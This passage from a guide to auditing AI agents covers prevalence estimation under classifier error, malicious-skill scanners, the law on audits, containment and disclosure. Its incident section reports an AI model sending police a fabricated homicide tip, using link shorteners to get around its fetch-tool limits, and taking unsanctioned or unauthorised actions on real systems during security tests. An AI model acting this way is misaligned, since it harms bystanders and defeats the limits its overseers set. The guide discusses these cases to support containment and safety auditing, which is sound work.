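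true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the rate weighted by agents becomes:

(0.212 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.162 / 0.85 = 19.1%

As a check, if 19.1% of agents have the flow, the classifier correctly flags 90% of them, which is 17.2% of all agents, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is another 4.0%. In total, it flags 21.2% of agents.

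The same correction raises the usage-weighted rate from 44% to 45.9%. This classifier's misses and false alarms cancel out at a flagged rate of 33%, so the correction raises rates that start above 33% and lowers those that start below it.

When a flow is fairly rare, specificity matters most because most agents don't have the flow and can only produce false alarms. Lowering the sensitivity in the example to 85% raises the estimate from 19.1% to 20.3%, while lowering the specificity to 90% instead reduces it to 14%. An auditor should therefore check plenty of agents that don't have the flow.

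*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a small validation sample can make a corrected estimate imprecise. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of HIV tests were positive, and correcting for misclassification lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, and the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

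The confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. The 95% interval around 19.1% would be roughly 12% to 26% if the auditor knew those rates exactly, and about 11% to 27% if the auditor estimated them by checking 100 agents with the flow and 100 without. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common interval methods treat the error rates as known.

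The formula also works when the classifier is a language model, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, but the error rates must apply to the agents in the audit. Suppose the classifier's specificity is 95% for popular agents but 90% for less popular ones, whose policies may be harder to interpret. Correcting each group separately gives an estimate of 14.1% instead of 19.1%.

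Borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions. In one subject, the graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, for each group. A value near zero means that the classifier does little better than guessing, and dividing by it greatly magnifies any error.

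### Bounds for agents that did not finish

The rates so far exclude 60 agents that didn't complete their tasks, which amounts to assuming that they resemble the agents in the same group that did. That assumption may be wrong, for example if agents that load many trackers time out more often.

As with apps whose traffic can't be decrypted, the auditor can avoid the assumption by calculating the two extremes, here from the uncorrected rates.

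| | Popular agents | Other agents | Weighted by agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unfinished agent has the flow | 45 / 100 = 45% | 30 / 200 = 15% | 16.2% |
| Every unfinished agent has the flow | 55 / 100 = 55% | 80 / 200 = 40% | 40.6% |

The gap of 24.4 percentage points is the weighted share of agents that didn't finish. Testing more agents wouldn't narrow it if the same share didn't finish, so the money may be better spent on getting those agents to work. When agents are weighted by use, the range is only 39% to 52%, because popular agents usually finished.

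To combine these bounds with the classifier correction, the auditor should first correct the estimate for the completed agents, then add the unfinished ones, which the classifier never labelled. This gives a range of 14.6% to 39.0%. The range excludes sampling error, so the full uncertainty is wider.

The auditor can narrow the range with evidence about why agents failed. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* shows how to do this for clinical data when only part of the missing data is related to the outcome. Suppose the auditor uses logs to trace half of the failures in each group to an outage on its own network. It can reasonably assign those agents the rate found among the completed agents in their group, which narrows the uncorrected range to between 18.7% and 30.9%.

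Bounds are also useful for disputed labels. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be dual-use security tools, and 27 to be false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121, which the paper leaves out of its precision figures. If only malicious skills count as correct, precision is 55% without the disputed skills and between 36% and 70% with them, depending on how many are malicious.

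Deleted listings raise the same problem. Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, and suspected that malicious skills were overrepresented among them. If these skills were included, the vulnerability rate would be between about 21% (if none were vulnerable) and 40% (if all were), although some may have been duplicates that would have been removed anyway.

### Why ten runs of one agent are not ten agents

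An auditor may also want to report the share of runs in which a flow occurs. If each of the 240 completed agents ran ten times, there are 2,400 runs, but runs of the same agent tend to give similar results. If an agent always behaves the same way, nine of its ten runs add no new information.

The intraclass correlation, here the share of variation that comes from differences between agents, measures how strong this agreement is. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which such agreement inflates the sample an auditor needs. For m runs per agent and a correlation of ρ:

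design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 2,400 runs give about as much precision as 2,400 / 5.5 = 436 independent runs. If the flow occurred in 20% of runs, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.8 percentage points, but an auditor who treated the runs as independent would report 1.6.

Running each agent more times hardly improves the ecosystem estimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated measurements of one item can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent measurements, where ρ is the correlation between the repeats. At a correlation of 0.5, each agent's runs are equivalent to at most two independent runs, so 240 agents can't provide more than the equivalent of 480, however often they run. Spreading the same 2,400 runs over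 480 agents, five each, would be equivalent to 800 independent runs. Repeated runs are still necessary to find rare flows in a single agent.

The true correlation could be quite different from 0.5. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured values between 0.304 and 0.774 on a set of assistant tasks, but those values describe agreement between runs of the same question, not runs of the same agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports the correlation both for all runs and for successful runs alone, because using only successful runs can bias the estimate.

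### Resampling whole agents

The design effect is awkward to combine with weights and a classifier correction. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, handles all of them together:

1. Draw 90 agents at random from the 90 completed popular ones, allowing repeats, and 150 from the 150 others.
2. Keep all ten runs of every agent drawn, and treat an agent drawn twice as two agents.
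3. Resample the agents used to check the classifier in the same way, and recalculate its error rates.
4. Calculate the weighted, corrected rate.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual runs instead would make the interval too narrow. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compares the two methods on 25,028 rows from 500 questions. Resampling rows gave an interval of 88.8% to 89.4%, while resampling whole questions gave 87.6% to 90.5%, almost five times as wide. By the paper's formula, the 25,028 rows carried about as much information as 812 independent rows.

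The bootstrap can be unreliable when there are few agents or few flagged cases. If the classifier flags none of 30 agents, every resample also contains none, and the interval has zero width. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had only 20 items to resample. For one rare outcome, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, because a few resamples contained almost no cases.

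Agents can also be related to one another. Of the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and the paper attributes this pattern to a few large campaigns. An auditor should resample by publisher if one publisher has many listings. This may not be enough, since *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found attackers republishing the same skill under new names.

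### Three scanners on the OpenClaw registry

The worked example assumes a classifier with known, fairly low error rates. The problem is much harder in practice, as skill registries show. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners whose results ClawHub displays. One is based on a language model, one searches code and text for dangerous patterns, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines.

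All three scanners gave a clear result for 61,990 skills and disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446, so the flagged share is 39% if one scanner is enough and 0.7% if all three must agree.

To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader test than whether it was malicious.

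| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 0.42 |
| Pattern search | 21.67% | 95.38% | 0.17 |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 0.10 |

The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged, so agreement among scanners that a skill is clean is weak evidence too.

Xiong and Zhang limit these error rates to the 276 skills they could match exactly to archived copies, because the reviewers' sample represents only those skills. In that group, VirusTotal flagged about 15% of the skills that the reviewers considered fine, nearly twice the share it flagged in the whole registry (about 8%). Putting its error rates from the 276 into the Rogan-Gladen formula for the whole registry therefore gives an impossible true rate of about −80%.

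### How much a prevalence figure depends on the detector

Liu and colleagues' estimate that 26.1% of skills have a vulnerability seems better supported. They checked their detector on 200 hand-labelled skills and found 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity. Adjusting for these error rates with the Rogan-Gladen correction raises the estimate only to 26.5%, and they put the true rate between 23% and 30%.

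But that range accounts only for errors in applying their definition of a vulnerability, which is broad. It covers 14 patterns, and almost half of the flagged skills had only low-severity ones, such as not specifying the exact version of a software dependency. Only 5.2% of all skills had a high-severity pattern. Counting only exploitable vulnerabilities would give a much lower rate from the same data, and statistical correction can't determine which definition is better.

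Other studies use different tests. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared scanner results for 67,453 skills and deliberately avoided estimating how many were malicious. One of the scanners they compared, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, warns about risky capabilities even when a skill openly discloses them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts only skills whose malicious behaviour the researchers confirmed, and *MalSkills* (2026) counts those that reviewers confirmed by hand.

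| Source | Skills | Share | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 48.71% | A SkillSpector warning |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% | Any of 14 risky patterns |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 7.75% | A VirusTotal flag |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 5.2% | A high-severity pattern |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 0.69% | Flags from all three scanners |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 0.27% | Malicious, confirmed by hand |
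| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 0.16% | Malicious, confirmed by behaviour |

The highest figure is about 300 times the lowest. The studies cover different registries and months, but even within Koc and colleagues' data, the rate ranges from about 7% to 49% depending on the scanner. The two confirmed figures are best read as lower limits, because the researchers checked only skills that a detector had already flagged.

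A small percentage can also apply to only a subset of the skills studied. Holzbauer and colleagues report that only 0.52% of skills "remain suspicious" once the surrounding code repository is taken into account. That is 15 of 2,887 cases that two scanners had already flagged, so it isn't a rate for the 238,180 skills in the study. The check also judged each repository as a whole, so it could have cleared a malicious skill in an otherwise respectable project.

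A headline that names the detector, such as "VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of ClawHub skills on 31 May 2026", is less striking than "26% of skills are vulnerable", but readers are less likely to misunderstand it.

### Measuring change over time

A rate can change because the agents, the list or the detector changed. Xiong and Zhang estimate that ClawHub's list grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, and more than half of the June skills were new since March. Suppose 20% of the older skills had a flaw throughout, but only 10% of the new ones did. The overall rate would fall from 20% to about 15% even if no one fixed any skills.

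The share of skills that VirusTotal flagged on the same registry fell even more sharply. In data from around March, Holzbauer and colleagues found that it flagged 4,421 of 12,213 skills, or 36.2%. At the end of May, Koc and colleagues found 5,225 flags among 65,640 skills with a result, or 8.0%. The number of flags rose by only 18% while the number of scanned skills grew more than fivefold. The new skills may have been much cleaner, the registry may have removed flagged ones, or VirusTotal or the way the registry recorded its results may have changed. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

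An auditor can separate them by planning ahead:

| Measurement | What a change suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Retest the same agents each time | Those agents, or the sites and services they use, have changed |
| Draw a new sample from the current list | The population as a whole has changed, including arrivals and departures |
| Run the new detector on the old records | The detector has changed |

The last check matters because the correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are known in every period. If the true rate in the worked example stayed at 19.1% but the classifier's specificity fell from 95% to 90%, the flagged rate would rise from 21.2% to 25.2%. The auditor could easily mistake that rise for an increase in the true rate.

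Retested agents gradually stop representing the list as some disappear and new ones arrive, so the auditor needs the new sample as well. The auditor should keep the agents that disappear in the results, marked as missing, and put bounds on the estimate to account for them. The auditor should also save the raw records, because the sources may not last. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline and the registry stopped providing the text of users' comments.

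### What a report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the estimate with different assumptions. A report should give at least:

- the list and its date, with the number of agents listed, sampled, completed and flagged in each group
- the unit it counts, how it treats copies, and the weights it uses
- the definition of a flagged case, the version of the detector and the dates it ran
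- the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the number and source of the cases used to measure them
- the result with and without correction, and the bounds for missing agents
- the number of runs per agent, and whether the interval comes from resampling runs, agents or publishers

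## Legal limits, ethics and access for outside auditors

When an auditor sends a commercial agent to a real shop's site, both the agent's provider and the shop may object. Either can close accounts, block connections or sue. The agent may also do something on the site that the auditor didn't intend, which makes these audits riskier for bystanders than a crawl that only loads pages.

### Terms of service

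Providers' terms often forbid practices that audits rely on. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, prohibit automated extraction of output and require accurate registration details, so an auditor who runs scripted tasks from accounts in invented names could violate both. Breaking such terms is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. The usual penalty is a closed account, which can end an audit halfway through, but the provider can also sue for damages.

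Scraping a website can breach its user agreement even if it doesn't break computer-crime law. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, found that the data company hiQ probably hadn't broken computer-crime law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. That November, a lower court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through fake accounts that its contractors created. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

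### Computer-access law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed the access one has. For years, researchers worried that violating a website's terms might count as a crime under the Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to use fictitious employers and job seekers to test hiring sites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington whether they could be prosecuted. The judge concluded that violating a public website's terms would not in itself break the CFAA, and dismissed the case as moot. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

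*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) carries more weight because it comes from the Supreme Court. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. The test is whether the "gates" to a part of a system are up or down for that person. In a footnote, the court left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

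In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites was not enough to justify charges. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a study of which advertisers receive a user's data may not count as security research.

Auditors are fairly safe if they use test accounts and look only at what those accounts contain. This includes opening their own conversation links in a logged-out browser. Guessing the links to other people's conversations, or trying an access key found in published code, is much riskier.

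### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose agent shops on Amazon from the user's own account, and a district court barred the agent from the site. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

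The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" on the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down a further request from Amazon on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and showed users a notice that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

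The ruling helps providers, but its benefit to auditors is less clear. An auditor who sends Comet to Amazon is the user, and therefore the person accessing the site. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The court in Perplexity's case distinguished that ruling, but an auditor who has received such a notice has a weaker claim to be acting with permission. The prudent response is to record the refusal as an audit finding and stop using the agent on that site.

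Where the browser runs could also change the outcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the ruling rested on the fact that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. With a cloud agent, the provider's computers make the request, so a court might treat the provider as the one accessing the site. WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections from their systems to other websites. If providers follow that advice, more agent traffic will pass through users' devices, where auditors can record it.

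### Data protection and recording one's own traffic

Using invented customers avoids most data-protection problems, but an audit can still collect personal data. An agent may open a page with real people's names, and donated records can contain messages from people who never agreed to take part. Under the GDPR, the auditor needs a lawful basis for handling such data and should collect only what is necessary for the study. The law relaxes some duties for research. For example, researchers may not have to notify every person in a dataset if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

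Recording traffic from one's own device is usually lawful in the United States, because federal wiretap law allows a party to a communication to record it. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent to record confidential communications. Volunteers should agree in writing to any recording on their devices, and the auditor should exclude anyone else who uses the same machine. A honeysite that logs keystrokes can record what people type when they arrive by accident, which is another reason to reject visitors without a valid private address, as Wang and colleagues did.

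Bypassing certificate pinning raises a separate issue under US copyright law, which restricts breaking technical protections on software. The law has an exemption for good-faith security research, and the government reviews that exemption every three years. In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research into bias and other harms in AI systems. It reasoned that the main obstacle to this research was companies' control over accounts, which copyright law doesn't govern.

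### What EU law lets researchers demand

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A broader group, including non-profit organisations, can access data that is already public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including through terms that banned eligible researchers from scraping.

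Both routes apply only to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An agent that fills in forms or edits files is not obviously a platform or a search engine. A chatbot's search function could qualify as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT search in 2025. But designating the search service would not automatically cover logs of what the company's agent did in a user's email account.

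The DSA may be more useful for getting data from the platforms where agents shop. Amazon's store is a designated platform, so an approved researcher could ask Amazon for data on how agents behave there, if the request concerned a systemic risk. Amazon's records would cover many agents and real customers, but only on Amazon.

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an agent's provider what personal data it holds about them and who has received it. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must normally name the actual recipients if the person asks, not just categories such as "service providers". Volunteers could make these requests and share the answers with an auditor. This is one of the few ways to learn about transfers between servers, although the auditor still depends on the provider to answer fully. The auditor could find some omissions by comparing the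 answers with recorded traffic.

### A safe harbour for AI researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researchers follow established practice for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Under the proposal, companies could not decide at their "sole discretion" who was acting in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed.

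Providers reasonably object that an attacker could claim to be a researcher to get an account exempt from suspension, which is valuable to anyone trying to misuse a model. They also object that tests can expose other users' data or reveal a flaw before the provider fixes it. An independent body, such as a university, could partly address the first objection by approving researchers in advance. But the provider would then know which accounts to treat specially, and an audit of ordinary behaviour needs accounts that the provider can't recognise. For such audits, it would be better for auditors to give a sealed list of their accounts to a third party, who opens it only if the provider suspends one of them.

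Companies have since offered narrower help. OpenAI gives some researchers credit to use its models, and Anthropic expanded its bug bounty in 2024 to pay people who find certain ways around its models' safeguards. In January 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt. These programmes mostly suit people looking for attacks. An auditor who finds that an agent lawfully sends email addresses to an analytics company may not qualify for a reward or protection.

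Even a generous promise from a provider binds only that provider. OpenAI can agree not to sue an auditor who tests ChatGPT's agent, but it can't give permission on behalf of Amazon or a police department whose website the agent visits.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It had been asked to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic's instructions barred it from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data, and sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged these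 instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The same article describes another case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. A more careful prompt would probably have helped in Philadelphia, but the second case suggests that a prompt isn't enough.

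Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. It describes these and other cases as having minimal real-world impact. Auditors who restrict an agent to a list of approved addresses should therefore enforce the list on the network, where a shortened link still has to connect to its real destination.

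A configuration error alone can also make a test environment fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the misconfigured environment left the model connected. An auditor can catch this error by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before each batch of runs.

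Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is a poor guide to a shopping audit, because the task was to break into a simulated network and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. But even a very low rate matters in a large study. If one run in 1,000 sent something false to a real organisation, an audit of 11,200 runs would produce about 11 such incidents.

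### Containing the agent

The harms of a page crawl, such as server load and wasted advertising, come mostly from its volume. Agents make fewer visits, but one visit can take the last table at a restaurant, waste an employee's time or publish somebody's address. Auditors therefore need to limit what each run can do as well as the number of runs.

| Safeguard | In practice | What can still go wrong |
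| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled sites | Build the shop or form on the auditor's server and block other destinations | The auditor can't block a cloud agent's connections |
| Read-only tasks | Ask for a price, not a purchase | The agent may submit a form anyway |
| Spending limit | Use a prepaid card with a small balance | Free bookings and messages cost the agent nothing |
| Live monitoring | Have a person or program watch each step, with the power to halt the run | A cloud agent may act before its provider displays the step |
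| Stop rule | Pause all runs after any unplanned action on a real site | It limits repeat harm but can't undo the first case |

With a local agent, the auditor can add a stronger barrier at the proxy. Browsers usually request a page with a GET message and submit a form with a POST message. The proxy can block every POST message except those going to the provider or to a site the auditor controls. This barrier is imperfect because some sites take an action when a visitor merely opens a link. It also blocks many trackers that use POST, so an auditor should not use these runs to count trackers.

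Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar control that the company built for its own tests, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Outside auditors usually know less about the agent, so they have more reason to begin without live access.

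A sensible order is to start on a honeysite, move to supervised read-only tasks on live sites, and allow submissions only with the site owner's permission. The honeysite pilot has to be large to be reassuring. If 300 runs produce no unplanned submissions, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean about ten unplanned submissions in the next 1,000 runs. The agent may also behave differently on a live site, so it still needs supervision there even if the pilot produces none.

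The auditor should write the stop rule before the first run and name the person who can invoke it. The rule should include a deadline for telling anyone affected, such as one working day. Someone has to read the logs every day to catch incidents in time to meet that deadline.

### Ethics review

University review boards mainly protect human participants. A board may decide that an audit of software has none, but the audit can still cause harm. Princeton's board determined that a study of how websites handle privacy requests was not human-subjects research. The researchers halted the study in December 2021 after their automated emails alarmed site owners, some of whom took the emails for legal threats.

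The *Menlo Report* (2012), a US guide to ethics in computing research, is a better fit because it recommends that researchers consider everyone a study could affect. For an agent audit, that includes shop staff, other customers and people whose data appears on a page. Auditors should ask the ethics board to review the containment plan even if formal approval isn't necessary. Outside a university, they can ask an independent adviser to review it. Auditors also need to justify any deception separately. Testing a form with an invented customer deceives nobody outside the study if the form is on a honeysite, but if it goes to a small business, it takes up a real person's time.

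### Disclosure with a deadline

Before publishing a dangerous flaw, auditors should report it privately to the provider and set a deadline for fixing it. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days. The deadline matters because companies respond very differently to such reports, as Perplexity and OpenAI did when Ukani and colleagues told them about the missing warnings.

If auditors disclose findings early, the provider can change the agent before data collection ends. A fair rule is to report at once anything that puts users at immediate risk, such as exposed passwords, and to hold other findings until the data is complete. A mismatch between traffic and a privacy policy rarely helps an attacker, so the provider usually needs only two or three weeks to check the facts before publication.

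One finding may involve several organisations. If a widget on a provider's chat page receives conversation text by mistake, both the provider and the widget's supplier need to know, and the supplier may have to delete what it received. An auditor whose scan finds flaws in hundreds of MCP servers needs a way to reach each operator.

### What to publish

Readers need enough data to check the results, but raw recordings are risky to release. Traffic logs can contain login cookies and access keys that still work. Honeysite logs contain visitors' network addresses. Donated sessions may reveal health or work details even after the auditor removes names, and hashing email addresses doesn't make them anonymous.

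The auditor can usually publish the task list, code, test dates and a table of each data type and recipient, with invented values in place of the originals. The auditor should close the test accounts and cancel their keys before releasing any part of a log. Other researchers could examine the full records under an agreement that forbids them from identifying anyone. The auditor should withhold instructions for exploiting a flaw until the provider has fixed it or the disclosure deadline has passed.

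Anthropic did not name most of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names protects the organisations but prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's account. In Philadelphia, by contrast, the police could confirm the tip from their own records.

### Audits with inside access

An auditor with access to the provider's systems can answer some questions that outside measurement can't, such as whether a server forwards data to an advertiser or whether a rule singles out researchers' accounts. Inside access also allows much larger searches. When Anthropic looked for further security incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

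Anthropic's earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company found that set, which contained a fourth incident, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator. An inside auditor therefore needs to know how the provider selected the records, and ideally should be able to sample from all the provider's records.

| | Outside audit | Inside audit |
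| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the questions | The auditor | Usually the auditor and provider, by contract |
| Evidence | Traffic, honeysite logs and answers from test accounts | Server logs, code and staff, where the contract allows |
| Typical blind spot | What happens on the provider's servers | Records the provider left out, and what other companies do with the data |
| Publication | The auditor decides, within the law | The provider may be able to redact or delay |

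Inside audits may soon become more common, because some AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results or that the audit will cover where agents send personal data.

Outside and inside audits would be more useful together. An outside auditor could run tasks from ordinary accounts, then give the inside auditor the seeded email addresses and the date of each run. The inside auditor could trace those addresses through the provider's servers and list every company that received them. If the provider learned which accounts were used only after the runs had finished, it could not have treated them differently during the runs.
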